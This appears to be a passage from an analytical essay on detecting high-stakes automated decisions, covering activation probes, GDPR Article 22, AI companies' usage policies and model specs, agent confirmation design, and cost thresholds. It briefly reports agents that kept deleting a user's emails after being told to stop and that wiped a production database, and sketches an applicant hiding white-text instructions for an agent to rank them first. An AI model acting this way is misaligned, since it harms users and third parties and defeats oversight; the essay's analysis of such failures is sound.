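The combination usually beat either method alone. For example, using a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 40% of texts where the probe was least certain worked as well as using it on all of them. Adding a fine-tuned model with one billion parameters improved the result even though that model was worse than the probe, presumably because the two made different mistakes. A prompted model of the same size made the result much worse. The combination came close to matching the best model, the prompted Llama-3.3-70B,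 with a fraction of the compute.

The middle of the ranking was a sensible place to look for doubtful cases because half the test texts were high-stakes. Most messages in ordinary traffic are harmless, so the middle of the ranking would consist of messages about things like recipes and holiday plans. The researchers say they wouldn't recommend this selection rule for real use.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used two fixed thresholds instead. The system accepts the probe's result when the score is very low or very high and sends anything in between to a larger model. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks rather than high stakes, but the arrangement is the same. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of uncertainty were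 wide. Google has since put such probes into the public version of Gemini.

Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short texts do badly on long ones. The stakes probes may have this problem too, since their training texts averaged about 100 tokens, while a benefit claim with its supporting documents can run to 10,000. The larger model in the second stage also cannot supply facts missing from the text.

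### Does the probe detect stakes or alarming words?

A classifier could do well on many of these texts by looking for words like "crisis" and "emergency". The researchers noticed that GPT-4o's first attempts relied heavily on such words, so they removed the texts with the most revealing ones. A classifier that only counted words could still label 88.9% of the training texts correctly. Its most useful signs of high stakes included "safety", "trust" and "crucial", and its signs of low stakes included "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers".

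The probe had learned more than this. A word-based classifier trained on the same data did far worse than the attention probe on the six test sets. A probe trained on texts in one language, tone, length or style also worked well on the others. In a five-week training project in January 2026, Wiryadi translated the test sets into Indonesian, a language absent from the training data. The average AUROC fell only from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma-3-12B. The drop from GPT-4o's texts to natural ones was much larger, at 6% to 13%.

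But individual words can still mislead the probe. McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand. In one, somebody had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit and worried that this was wrong. The probe labelled the prompt high-stakes, but changed its label when they deleted the word "emergency". Jokes about serious subjects sometimes lowered the score, as did a prompt that began with a holiday itinerary for Barcelona and then asked how to harass people in the street. The probe also failed on prompts that described a crime in ethical language, such as "responsible money laundering".

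This weakness could matter even when nobody is trying to fool the probe, because organisations record serious decisions in dull language. "Claim 4471: status changed to closed" contains no word that suggests an emergency, but it may mean that a family has lost its housing benefit. The six test sets consist mostly of medical texts, emotional posts and harmful requests, so they reveal little about how a probe would perform on administrative records. The closest is ToolACE, which contains calls to software functions, and the probes did poorly on it.

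### "Could cause harm" is a different label from "significant effect"

Even a probe that applied the researchers' definition perfectly would mislabel many texts by the standard of Article 22. The second column of this table shows how their definition would probably apply to some examples, not scores from a probe.

| Text | Could it lead to serious harm? | Would it meet Article 22's threshold? |
|---|---|---|
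| A resident asks how to document illegal dumping by a chemical plant | Yes | No, because there is no decision about a person |
| A chatbot user describes chest pain and asks whether to wait until Monday | Yes | Normally no, because the chatbot gives advice and the user decides |
| Software refuses an online loan application | Yes | Yes |
| Software approves a claim for child benefit | Hardly | Yes, as a legal effect |
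| Software deducts €4 from a driver's pay for an invalid trip | Hardly | Yes, as a legal effect |
| "Customer 2207, score 86%" | Impossible to tell | Depends on what the recipient does with the score |

The dumping example comes from the training data, where it is labelled high-stakes. The label fits, since bad advice could leave a polluted coast unprotected. A probe would therefore be right to flag the message as high-stakes, but it would be wrong to treat that flag as a sign that the law applies, because software has not decided anything about the resident.

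The approved benefit and the €4 deduction have the opposite problem. A person scoring their stakes from 1 to 10 would probably give each a 2, so a probe trained on harm would likely miss such cases however accurate it became. Such a probe would fit Britain's rule for the police somewhat better, because that rule counts only adverse effects.

Another difference is that the researchers' definition concerns what a language model might cause, while Article 22 concerns a decision an organisation has made. Suppose a woman pastes a letter into a chatbot and asks what it means. The letter says the council's software has stopped her housing benefit. The conversation is high-stakes because poor advice could make her miss the appeal deadline. Article 22 may well cover the council's decision, but it doesn't cover the chatbot's explanation. A probe would respond to the decision and the explanation together,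 and its single score can't separate them.

These differences would lower the AUROC if lawyers relabelled the texts. For example, ranking the chest pain above the approved benefit is correct by GPT-4o's labels but would be wrong by legal ones. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, so we can't use the AUROC of 0.916 to estimate how well a probe would find decisions with a significant effect.

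The mismatch matters little to a developer who only wants a chatbot to be careful, but it is a problem if an organisation uses the score to decide who gets a notice or a human review.

### Whether later work uses legal labels

He and colleagues criticise these test sets for using broad, loosely specified rules that no expert validated. To compare with their probes, they trained a language model as a classifier and gave it instructions that were closer to the law, telling it to flag conversations about "legal status, immigration, criminal liability, or regulatory consequences", among other things. But they trained and scored it on the existing GPT-4o labels, so they could not tell whether it followed the law any better.

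The closest criteria come from a study of how people use chatbots. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude by whether mistakes could be undone, whom the task would affect outside the conversation, and how large its financial, legal or safety impact was. Among conversations with an assessable task, 12% were high-stakes. The share was about 24% for legal and financial guidance.

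Asking whether a mistake can be undone resembles the Article 29 Working Party's criterion of a prolonged or permanent impact. The question about outsiders fits the law less well, because a dismissal affects an employee just as much if nobody outside the company hears about it. The researchers also did little to check the labels against human judgement. For each characteristic they compared the model's labels with their own on 10 conversations, found 56% accuracy, and rewrote the instructions until the model got all 10 right. This doesn't show how well the model would label other conversations, because they had revised the instructions to fit those 10.

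Newer work on probes still takes labels from a model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses a language model as the judge and lists better labels among its next steps. The *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* uses categories from a law but applies them to descriptions of whole systems. None of these projects labels individual decisions by whether a court or regulator would find a legal or similarly significant effect.

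A small number of such labels might be enough. In a summary of their work, McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled texts from the intended setting raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that adding 256 raised it above 0.97, better than the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. If a lawyer needed ten minutes per decision, labelling 256 of a bank's account freezes would take about 43 hours, which the bank could afford.

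However, it would have to give the lawyer facts about the customer and the review process as well as the text. GPT-4o judged the stakes in those 256 texts from the text alone, and the probe was trained on its judgments. A lawyer's labels would also depend on the additional facts. If the probe gets only "account frozen: suspected fraud", identical texts will have different labels, and no amount of training will enable the probe to tell them apart.

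## AI assistants and agents: rules for high-stakes requests and actions

Companies that build general-purpose language models often can't find out whom their models' answers affect, whereas a bank that wants to label its account freezes can look up whose accounts it froze. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, may not know whether a customer will use an answer to reject a tenant or to write a novel.

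Both companies therefore publish two kinds of document. A usage policy binds the customer, who must have a human review serious decisions. A behaviour document describes how the model should act, and the company trains the model to follow it. The behaviour document matters more once the model is an agent, meaning it has tools to send an email, buy a ticket or submit a form while its user is doing something else.

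### What the customer agrees to

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review every "High-risk AI Recommendation" before anyone acts on it. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field and the authority to change the output. The customer must also tell the person concerned that AI helped produce the decision, but need not name Claude. These duties apply in eleven areas: personal advice on legal, medical and financial matters, and decisions about people's credit, insurance, housing, employment, education, access to health care, public benefits and services, and legal status.

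OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". An action counts as high-stakes if it materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or "other consequential interests". OpenAI names twelve sensitive areas but introduces them with "such as", so the list isn't exhaustive.

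Article 22's prohibition doesn't apply to a European lender whose staff properly review each loan application, but the two policies still cover that lender, which complies with them through the review. Anthropic describes what the reviewer has to do, while OpenAI leaves "human review" undefined, so an employee who approves every decision without examining it might satisfy OpenAI's wording.

This is how the policies would probably apply to some decisions from earlier cases, if the software ran on each company's model:

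| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking people who applied to rent a flat | Covered, because the housing entry includes ranking | Probably covered, if the ranking affects who gets the flat |
| Freezing a current account over suspected fraud | Unclear, because the credit entry is about loans and similar products | Probably covered, as a financial activity |
| Deducting €4 from a driver's pay | Covered if the model judges the driver, but not if it applies a fixed rule | Doubtful, because €4 may not be a "material" effect |
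| Granting child benefit in full | Covered, but exempt from human review where the law permits | Probably covered, with no exception for favourable results |
| Hiding a politician's posts | Outside all eleven areas | Outside the named areas, but possibly a "consequential interest" |

Anthropic's policy addresses some cases that lawmakers can get wrong. It exempts favourable decisions but not partial approvals, so an office that grants someone a smaller benefit than they are entitled to still needs a reviewer. Its credit entry includes producing a score that someone uses to decide on a loan, however strongly the lender relies on it, whereas a German court would consider the degree of reliance.

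The exclusions are easier to exploit. Anthropic exempts a fixed rule "where the model exercises no judgment about the individual", so a lender could try to qualify by converting its credit model into 300 if-then rules. Anthropic also exempts internal summaries that are not the final recommendation. An employer could claim this exemption even if recruiters in practice use the summaries to decide whom to call.

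Both companies have changed which uses they restrict. An older Anthropic policy prohibited automated decisions about employment and housing. By August 2025, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, the company allowed these uses and required safeguards only when the model's output was "consumer-facing". A landlord who privately ranked applicants could have argued that the safeguards didn't apply because no consumer saw the output. The current policy does not limit the safeguards to consumer-facing output.

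OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) barred automating high-stakes "decisions". The current version replaces that word with "actions" and also mentions transactions, submissions and "other steps". The new wording suits agents better, because an agent can do serious damage without deciding anything about anybody, for example by submitting a form late or to the wrong office.

Customers are also responsible for what their agents do, and Anthropic states this explicitly for actions an agent takes through tools, browsers or connected systems. If Anthropic suspects a breach, it may warn the customer or cut off access. Neither policy gives rejected applicants a way to contest the decision, so they still have to rely on the law.

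### What the model should do by itself

The model's own behaviour matters most for the users least likely to have a compliance department. A landlord with one flat to let, for example, has probably never read a usage policy.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking "more consequential actions" need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The version of 29 October 2026 centres on five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and acting with care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected.

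Those are broad aims, but the Spec also ranks instructions. Nobody except OpenAI can override a root-level rule, while users can explicitly override a user-level one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports three provisions that bear on serious actions:

- The model should check with users when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection. Sending an angry email is the Spec's example of something a user might regret.
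- The model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This is a root-level rule.
- The principle "Control and communicate side effects" has moved from root level to user level.

Mowshowitz regrets the last change, but also cites output from Anthropic's model Opus saying that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

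Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) puts more weight on character. Anthropic wants Claude to be like a person with good personal values who is also extremely good at their job. Claude should help the people it works for, and society, while avoiding unsafe or unethical actions. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast with OpenAI's rules of action has widened.

Each approach has a weakness when it comes to recognising serious decisions. Testing whether an agent was thoughtful about the person who sent a file is much harder than testing whether it asked before deleting the file. A rule is easier to test, but it only helps if its author foresaw something like the case at hand. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are never in doubt, so they teach little about difficult cases. This is a drawback when the difficult cases involve decisions such as freezing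 an account or doubling an insurance premium.

A behaviour document also describes intended behaviour, which models may not yet achieve. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### How an agent decides when to stop and ask

An agent that asked before every step would be useless, but it has to ask before some of them or it would eventually cause serious harm. Users tend to give short instructions, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that fill in the missing details while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". Developers can decide when the agent stops to ask by writing a fixed list of actions, relying on the model's judgement, or running a separate check.

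A fixed list might require approval before the agent sends, buys or deletes anything. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* also lists things users should not automate at all, including stock trading and decisions made without human involvement in areas such as credit and housing. Ordinary software can enforce a list of function names regardless of how the model interprets the situation. But a list that includes "delete" does not cover "archive", and it cannot distinguish suspending a passenger's account from suspending a driver's, because both use the same function.

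The model's judgement is more flexible, because the model can read the messages and distinguish a newsletter from a message sent by someone looking for a home. But a single misunderstanding can cause both the bad action and the failure to ask about it. If the model takes "clear my inbox" to mean that the user wants every message deleted, it has no reason to check first.

Two incidents in early 2026 led the programmer Patrick Lambert to distrust safeguards that exist only as instructions in the prompt (*Ensuring proper AI security controls*, 2026). In February, an agent belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, began deleting Yue's emails in bulk and continued after Yue told it to stop. In April, a company founder said that an agent had deleted the firm's production database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. Lambert argues that with such safeguards "the control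 and the actor live in the same location." An instruction in the prompt competes with everything the model learned in training, and the software may drop it when shortening a long conversation. Lambert instead put the controls for a home-made assistant into the harness, the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools.

A separate check is meant to keep the flexibility without relying on the agent to monitor itself. A second model, or an activation probe if compute is limited, examines the pending action and can block it or ask the user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes combining such a check with user rules for dots, which are always-on agents that work across a user's connected apps. Users define what their dots may do alone and can set "Custom Rules", and OpenAI also runs "a separate check before dots act".

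The check's accuracy depends on its input. If it receives only "archive message 212", it can't detect that the message is from a family whose lease ends on Friday. The harness also has to pass on the message itself, and preferably the user's original request.

#### What an error rate would have to measure

Yue's emails and the lost database show that an agent can ignore or misjudge a limit, but not how often this happens. Measuring the frequency requires a test with a large set of actions, in which people have marked the ones that should prompt the agent to ask a question. The test can then measure how often the agent fails to ask when it should and how often it asks needlessly.

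The meaning of the rates depends largely on who marks the actions. If the testers mark only purchases, deletions and embarrassing emails, all of which could hurt the user, an agent could get a perfect score without ever asking about an action that hurts somebody else.

Rates per action can also make an agent look more reliable than it is over a whole job. If an agent asks first on 90% of the actions where it should, and a job contains ten of them, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This assumes that the misses are independent, but an agent that misreads one rental application may misread all ten in the same way. Fewer jobs would then go wrong, but those that did would be much worse. A developer should therefore report how many whole jobs go wrong as well as how many actions.

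Asking the user to confirm an action also doesn't guarantee that they will catch a mistake. If the agent asks in 90% of the cases where it is making a mistake, and the user notices the mistake in half of those, confirmation stops only 45% of the mistakes.

### An inbox with a rental application in it

Suppose a woman in Dublin is letting a flat and has 300 unread emails, 40 of them applications for the flat. She tells her AI agent to clear her inbox, deal with whatever it can, and not bother her with small things.

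The agent starts by deleting newsletters and filing the electricity bill. If it makes a mistake with either task, the landlord suffers, and she can complain to the company that built the agent.

It then moves the forty applications into a folder. This does no harm if she opens the folder that evening. But if she has already arranged to choose a tenant on Thursday and doesn't open the folder until the following week, all forty applicants lose their chance at the flat because their applications were moved.

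Next the agent writes a short summary of each application. Anthropic's policy would probably treat these as internal summaries that need no review. One reads "self-employed, no payslips" and leaves out the two years of accounts the applicant attached. The landlord can still open the original application, but the summary gives her a reason not to.

The agent then ranks the applications, with the tenants who look most reliable at the top. Of the steps so far, this one most clearly crosses the threshold in Anthropic's policy, because the housing entry includes ranking an application. A person with relevant experience, probably the landlord, must now review the ranking before using it, and the applicants must be told that AI was involved.

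Whether Article 22 applies to the ranking depends on how she uses it. If she reads all forty applications and makes up her own mind, the decision is hers. If she reads only the top five and picks from those, the other 35 are in effect rejected automatically, like the applicants whose résumés the recruiter never opened. Losing the chance of a home is probably serious enough to meet the threshold, at least for someone with few alternatives.

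Finally, the agent emails the 35 applicants to say the flat is no longer available and archives their applications. By this point, software has almost certainly made a decision about each of them.

So the sorting becomes a decision when an applicant's chances no longer depend on a person reading the application. In this example, that happens when the agent ranks the applicants, before it sends anything. If "send" were on a list of actions that need approval, the agent would stop at the rejection emails, but by then the landlord may have chosen her tenant from the top five.

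The agent can't tell how far down the list she will read. It could ask her, or it could keep every application visible and send no rejections until she has opened them. Sorting 40 messages is easy to undo, but rejections are harder to reverse because the 35 people told that the flat has gone will look elsewhere.

If the landlord gives a clear instruction, such as "turn down anyone with a pet", and an applicant writes that he has two cats, the agent is carrying out a decision she has already made, which Anthropic exempts. But if another applicant mentions that her sister's dog stays at weekends, the agent should ask the landlord, because deciding whether that counts as having a pet takes judgement.

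### People outside the conversation

Confirmation works best when the person who approves an action also bears its consequences. An agent that is about to buy a non-refundable flight for €640 can show its user the date and price, and the user, who is paying, has good reason to read them.

The landlord has much less reason to read the message "Archive 287 emails?" If she clicks "yes" without looking, her inbox will be tidier, but 35 strangers will lose a flat. The agent has asked only about the effect on her, which is that some messages will disappear from view, and not about the effect on the strangers.

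Her click could even leave the applicants worse off, because she can now say that a human approved the rejections, which seems to put them outside Article 22. Her approval would not count under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, because she considered none of the applications, but the applicants can't tell that from the email they got.

A better question would be about the applicants instead of the messages: "This will turn down 35 applicants for the flat, and you haven't opened 31 of their applications. Do you want to read them first?" Answering takes the landlord some time, and she may still go ahead without reading them. But she would have to ignore a plain statement of what she was doing, and the harness could record that she did.

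The agent leaves the choice of tenant to the landlord and only asks her to make it herself. Most landlords would be alarmed to learn that an agent had chosen for them. One could reasonably object that an agent works for its user and shouldn't appoint itself the applicants' representative, and Mowshowitz quotes a Model Spec passage warning that a model substituting its own judgement risks "paternalism or worse". But the agent here doesn't replace the landlord's judgement with its own.

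It is less clear what should happen if she tells the agent to stop asking. Controlling side effects is now a user-level principle in the Model Spec, so she can override it for effects on her own files, which seems right, but the applicants have not agreed to waive it. Root-level rules might give them some protection. According to Mowshowitz, the new version puts more emphasis at that level on preventing the exposure of private information and violations of the law. OpenAI (2025) had also aimed to prevent serious harm to "users or others". But to apply a rule against breaking the law, the agent must first recognise that sending 35 unread rejections may break it, which requires the judgement about stakes that the rule was supposed to supply.

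It is also unclear whether a rejection counts as a "side" effect. It does for the landlord, who asked for a clear inbox, but the applicant sees it as the only effect. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that the rule on simulations should cover all of an action's effects, not just its side effects.

Paying attention to applicants also creates a risk, because they write part of what the agent reads. An applicant could add a line in white text telling the agent to rank their application first. The new Model Spec includes manipulation by third parties among its sources of risk. An agent should therefore consider what happens to applicants without obeying their instructions. Human letting agents make this distinction every day, but a classifier reading one block of text can easily miss it.

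### Will data protection law govern agents?

In *The ADM moment*, the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min argues that laws such as the EU's AI Act regulate a product when it enters the market, while privacy law applies each time someone processes personal data. On this view, only privacy law can keep up with an agent whose tasks nobody knew in advance.

The example of the landlord's inbox fits this argument. The developer sold the agent as a general assistant, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention private renting. But data protection law applies as soon as the agent opens a rental application, even though neither the developer nor the landlord thought of the product as tenant-screening software.

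Min also argues that as AI becomes more accurate than people, the case for human oversight under AI laws weakens, but the case for the rules on automated decisions does not, because those rules rest on self-determination. For example, an applicant may want to explain a missed payment to a person even if the agent's predictions about tenants are excellent.

The AI Act and data protection law differ less than this contrast suggests. The AI Act can still apply after a product reaches the market, since an employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants can take on the provider's duties. Data protection law also covers accuracy. Under Recital 71 of the GDPR, organisations should correct inaccuracies and minimise the risk of errors. And political decisions can still override a rule based on self-determination, as happened when Britain replaced Article 22.

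Many mistakes agents make also fall outside the rules on automated decisions. The agent that deleted the production database seriously harmed the founder, but it hadn't made a decision about a person. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so it probably wouldn't apply if someone's agent declined wedding invitations on their behalf and offended their relatives.

A more practical objection is that data protection law places most of its duties on whoever decides why and how to use the data. Here that is the landlord, who can't retrain the agent or see how it ranks people. The developer could change the agent's behaviour for every landlord at once, but may have few duties to these applicants. Product rules apply to the developer more directly, which is a good reason to have both kinds of law.

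When a landlord skims applicants' emails on her phone, nobody can later establish which ones she read. Data protection law can be easier to apply if she uses an agent, because the agent's harness can record every message it opened, how it ranked them, and whether she looked at any before the rejections went out. If the harness keeps this record, an applicant who requests their data or a regulator who investigates has a much better chance of finding out whether the landlord or the agent made the decision.

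## Turning the legal criteria into a test a model can run, and how it fails

A stakes classifier has to label a decision before it takes effect. The legal tests differ between countries, but they mostly depend on the same facts: whether there is an outcome about a person, what it does to them, and how far a human was involved. A bank could ask a language model seven questions about these facts whenever its fraud software is about to act. Ordinary software would then combine the answers into a probability, and an employee would review the case if the probability was high enough.

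The model can find some of the answers in the text of the pending action. Others have to come from the bank, which is the "deployer" (the AI Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system), and nobody can know the rest yet.

| Question | Visible in the text | Obtainable from the deployer | Unknowable at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an outcome about a person? | Usually | Whether the account belongs to a person or a company | Nothing important |
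| In which domain? | Usually | What the system is for | Nothing important |
| What changes for the person? | Only the immediate change | Their contract, other accounts, wages and upcoming payments | Money or help they can get elsewhere |
| For how long? | Rarely | How long similar decisions lasted | How long this one will last |
| Can anyone undo it? | Rarely | How quickly staff can reverse the decision | Whether anyone can repair the consequences |
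| Who relies on the output? | No | Which teams and clients receive it now | Who will use it next year |
| Does a human really decide? | No | Reviewers' authority, workload and record of disagreeing | Whether the reviewer will consider this case properly |

The text says almost nothing about reliance or human involvement, which decided much of the SCHUFA and Uber litigation.

It would be a mistake to give points for each answer and add them up, because Article 22 sets conditions that must all hold. A decision can be long, irreversible and ruinous and still fall outside the rule if a competent person made it. The probability that the rule covers a decision is therefore a product:

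*p* = P(decision about a person) × P(significant effect, given a decision) × P(no meaningful human involvement, given both)

The questions about change, duration and reversibility all contribute to the middle term. They are alternatives because the Article 29 Working Party joins its criteria with "or", and because a short freeze can be serious if it falls on the wrong day.

The model must also be able to output "unknown". If it treats a blank as "no", every gap in the bank's records will make the decision look less harmful. Filling the blank with the average for similar decisions is better.

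### A freeze on a Friday evening

A bank's software flags a transfer as suspicious and is about to act on the instruction "Freeze account 5531: suspected fraud". The text shows that there is an outcome and that it concerns finance.

The bank's records also show that 5531 is a private customer's current account and her only account there. Her wages of €2,100 arrived that morning, and her rent of €950 leaves on Monday. The fraud team is away until Monday, and half of last year's freezes lasted more than two days. The bank doesn't know whether she has savings elsewhere or a landlord who would accept late rent.

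A lawyer might settle the case at the question of what changes, because the freeze suspends the customer's contractual right to use her money, and a legal effect of any size counts. The bank could reply that the same contract lets it freeze suspicious accounts, so her rights haven't changed. The British regulator's draft guidance avoids this argument by relying on the effect on the customer's finances, and the classifier can do the same.

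Suppose the model assigns a probability of 100% to this being a decision about a person, 40% to it having a significant effect, and 95% to nobody reviewing the freeze first. The product is 38%. For another customer, who has €6,000 in a second account at the same bank, the product might be 1%. If the model had only the text, it would have to give both freezes the average for all freezes, perhaps 5%.

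The software could flag the freeze and still guard against theft by holding the suspicious transfer and letting everything else through until an on-call employee has looked at the case.

### How high the probability has to be

Flagging an ordinary decision has a cost, c_false, and so does missing a high-stakes one, c_missed. If the classifier flags a decision, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of error is (1 − *p*) × c_false. If it doesn't flag, the expected cost is *p* × c_missed. It should flag when the second is larger:

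*p* × c_missed > (1 − *p*) × c_false, which rearranges to *p* > c_false / (c_false + c_missed)

If a false alarm costs €6 in staff time and a missed case does €294 of harm, a missed case costs 49 times as much and the threshold is 6/300, or 2%. (Reviewing a genuine case takes staff time too, so the €294 here is €300 of avoidable harm minus the €6 that the review would have cost.)

At 2%, the classifier flags the customer whose rent is due but not the one with a second account. With only the text, it would have to flag both customers and every other freeze. In this example, the bank's records mostly reduce false alarms.

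The bank pays for false alarms, while customers bear most of the harm from missed cases, so the bank has a reason to understate that harm. If it counted only the €18 it spends on handling a complaint for each missed case, the threshold would rise to 6/24, or 25%, with no change to the model.

The threshold also doesn't show how many flags will be right, since that depends on how common serious decisions are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are high-stakes, and the classifier catches 80% of those and flags 5% of the rest:

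| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 80 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 495 | 9,405 |

About one flag in seven is right. That 14% is well above the 2% threshold, so every flag is worth checking. If a false alarm counts as one unit and a miss as 49, the classifier's 495 false alarms and 20 misses total 1,475 units, compared with 4,900 for flagging nothing and 9,900 for flagging everything.

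If only 10 of the 10,000 were high-stakes, fewer than 2% of the same classifier's flags would be correct, and the bank would be better off ignoring them. A classifier that works well on account freezes can therefore be useless on card payments.

### Whether models act on stated costs

A developer could tell the model how serious each error would be and let it decide. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in emergency medicine, where the same formula determines when to send a patient to hospital.

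Yamin and colleagues started from an earlier study, which found that OpenAI's consumer service ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care for only 48% of clear emergencies. The service reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. They asked this model and five others how likely each patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate conversation, what the patient should do. By comparing the answers, they could work out how much weight each model gave to missing an emergency relative to sending someone to hospital unnecessarily. For example, a model that sends patients to hospital once it estimates a 10% chance of an emergency is acting as if a missed emergency were nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

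The models they plotted were good at ranking the patients, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99, so the service's failure was probably due in large part to where it drew the line. Told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as costly as an unnecessary referral, GPT-5-mini raised the share of emergencies it sent to hospital by roughly 50%, with no more unnecessary referrals. (There were only 64 clear emergencies, apparently four patients in 16 versions each, so this is evidence about very few medical conditions.)

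The researchers then gave the models seven cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 followed them closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted to them when they answered without a reasoning step. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. When the researchers stated no costs, the implied ratio varied with the model and even with its reasoning setting.

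A bank that wants a ratio of 49:1 therefore shouldn't rely on writing it in the prompt. It can ask the model only for the probability and let ordinary software apply the threshold. But most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated. Among patients given a 10% chance of needing emergency care, for example, the share who needed it was not 10%. At a threshold of 2%, a model that gives a probability of 1% when it should give 3% will miss cases it had correctly ranked as doubtful.

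The researchers suggest having experts review a sample of local cases, then choosing the threshold whose mistakes on those cases would have done the least harm. A threshold meant to be 2% might need to be set at 7% on the model's scale. This works as long as the model still ranks cases well and new cases resemble the sample. It would be harder for a bank than for a hospital, because doctors can usually establish who was seriously ill, while two lawyers may never agree on whether a three-day account freeze was significant.

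### What happens when the classifier consults rulings

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to be careful about showing a model similar rulings from a database, though doing so seems sensible because the legal criteria are vague. The researchers tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 65 requests for refunds, repairs and similar remedies, all close calls that the model sometimes approved and sometimes refused. They placed three nearly identical past cases beside each request.

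In one request, an Airbnb guest complained that the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved a refund in three of six attempts when given no past cases. It approved none when given three weaker complaints marked "deny", and all six when the same complaints were marked "approve". Across all requests, changing only the recorded outcomes raised its approval rate by 39 percentage points. Warning the model that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 22 points.

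Four of the seven models followed the recorded outcomes in this way. The largest Claude and GPT models did not, but the facts of the past cases still influenced them. With the outcomes removed, all six Claude and GPT models had approval rates 13 to 41 points lower when shown strong past cases than when shown weak ones. Having only ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience next to a past case in which a guest had no water at all.

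Both effects could mislead a stakes classifier. The Amsterdam district court found in 2021 that ride assignment had no significant effect on drivers, and the appeal court found the opposite two years later. A database that still contains the 2021 outcome would push some models toward the wrong answer. In the experiment, reversing every outcome in a searchable store of cases shifted DeepSeek's decisions by 25 points. Keeping the database up to date would help prevent this error, but it would not remove the contrast effect. A model given the case of a politician who lost 95% of his audience for most of a year may then rate a weekend without a bank account as trivial, although the ruling did not make that level of harm a minimum.

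Showing a model past cases with correct outcomes can also reduce its agreement with human annotators. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with a panel of annotators in 95% of its decisions when it saw no past cases. When it saw retrieved cases with their correct outcomes, its agreement fell by 15 points, and that of Claude Opus 5.5 fell by 20. This comparison covers only 39 requests, and the written policy did not directly settle most of them, so the annotators' view is not the only reasonable one.

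Real rulings rarely closely match a new case, so their outcomes should influence the model less. When Yao and colleagues showed DeepSeek cases written for a different request, the effect of the outcomes fell to 6 points, too small to distinguish from zero, but the contrast effect remained at 17 points. A bank could label each freeze twice, once with the rulings and once with only the criteria drawn from them, and send any freeze whose labels differ to a lawyer.

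Often there will be no suitable ruling. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested what models do then. Each item was a passage from an American court opinion that cited another case, with the description of that case's holding removed. The model had to pick the right holding from five. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from elsewhere and offered "none of these" as a sixth option. Six text-generating models, mostly cheap ones on low reasoning settings, still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items.

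Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious one, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the items where no listed holding was right, and wrongly answered "none" in 26% of the items that included the right holding.

No court in the cases above has ruled on a weekend freeze of a customer's only account. A classifier asked for the closest ruling might return the 2021 judgment that a temporary block on Uber drivers was not significant, as if it applied here. The classifier needs to be able to report that no ruling applies, and the lack of a ruling must not count as evidence that the decision is ordinary. The bank would then fall back on the seven questions.

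A second model can catch some of these errors. When an answer from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was accepted only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, but the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3% to 12.7%. When Demir counted a wrong citation as ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half the items to a person. A bank that sets this ratio at 49:1 may find it cheaper to have lawyers write down in advance how each type of ruling applies to its freezes.

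### The Commission's four levels

The questions and the threshold apply to one decision at a time. A bank should also assess the whole freezing system before launch. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for the European Commission's research department, offers a method. The note is meant for researchers applying for EU funding and "does not constitute official EU guidance".

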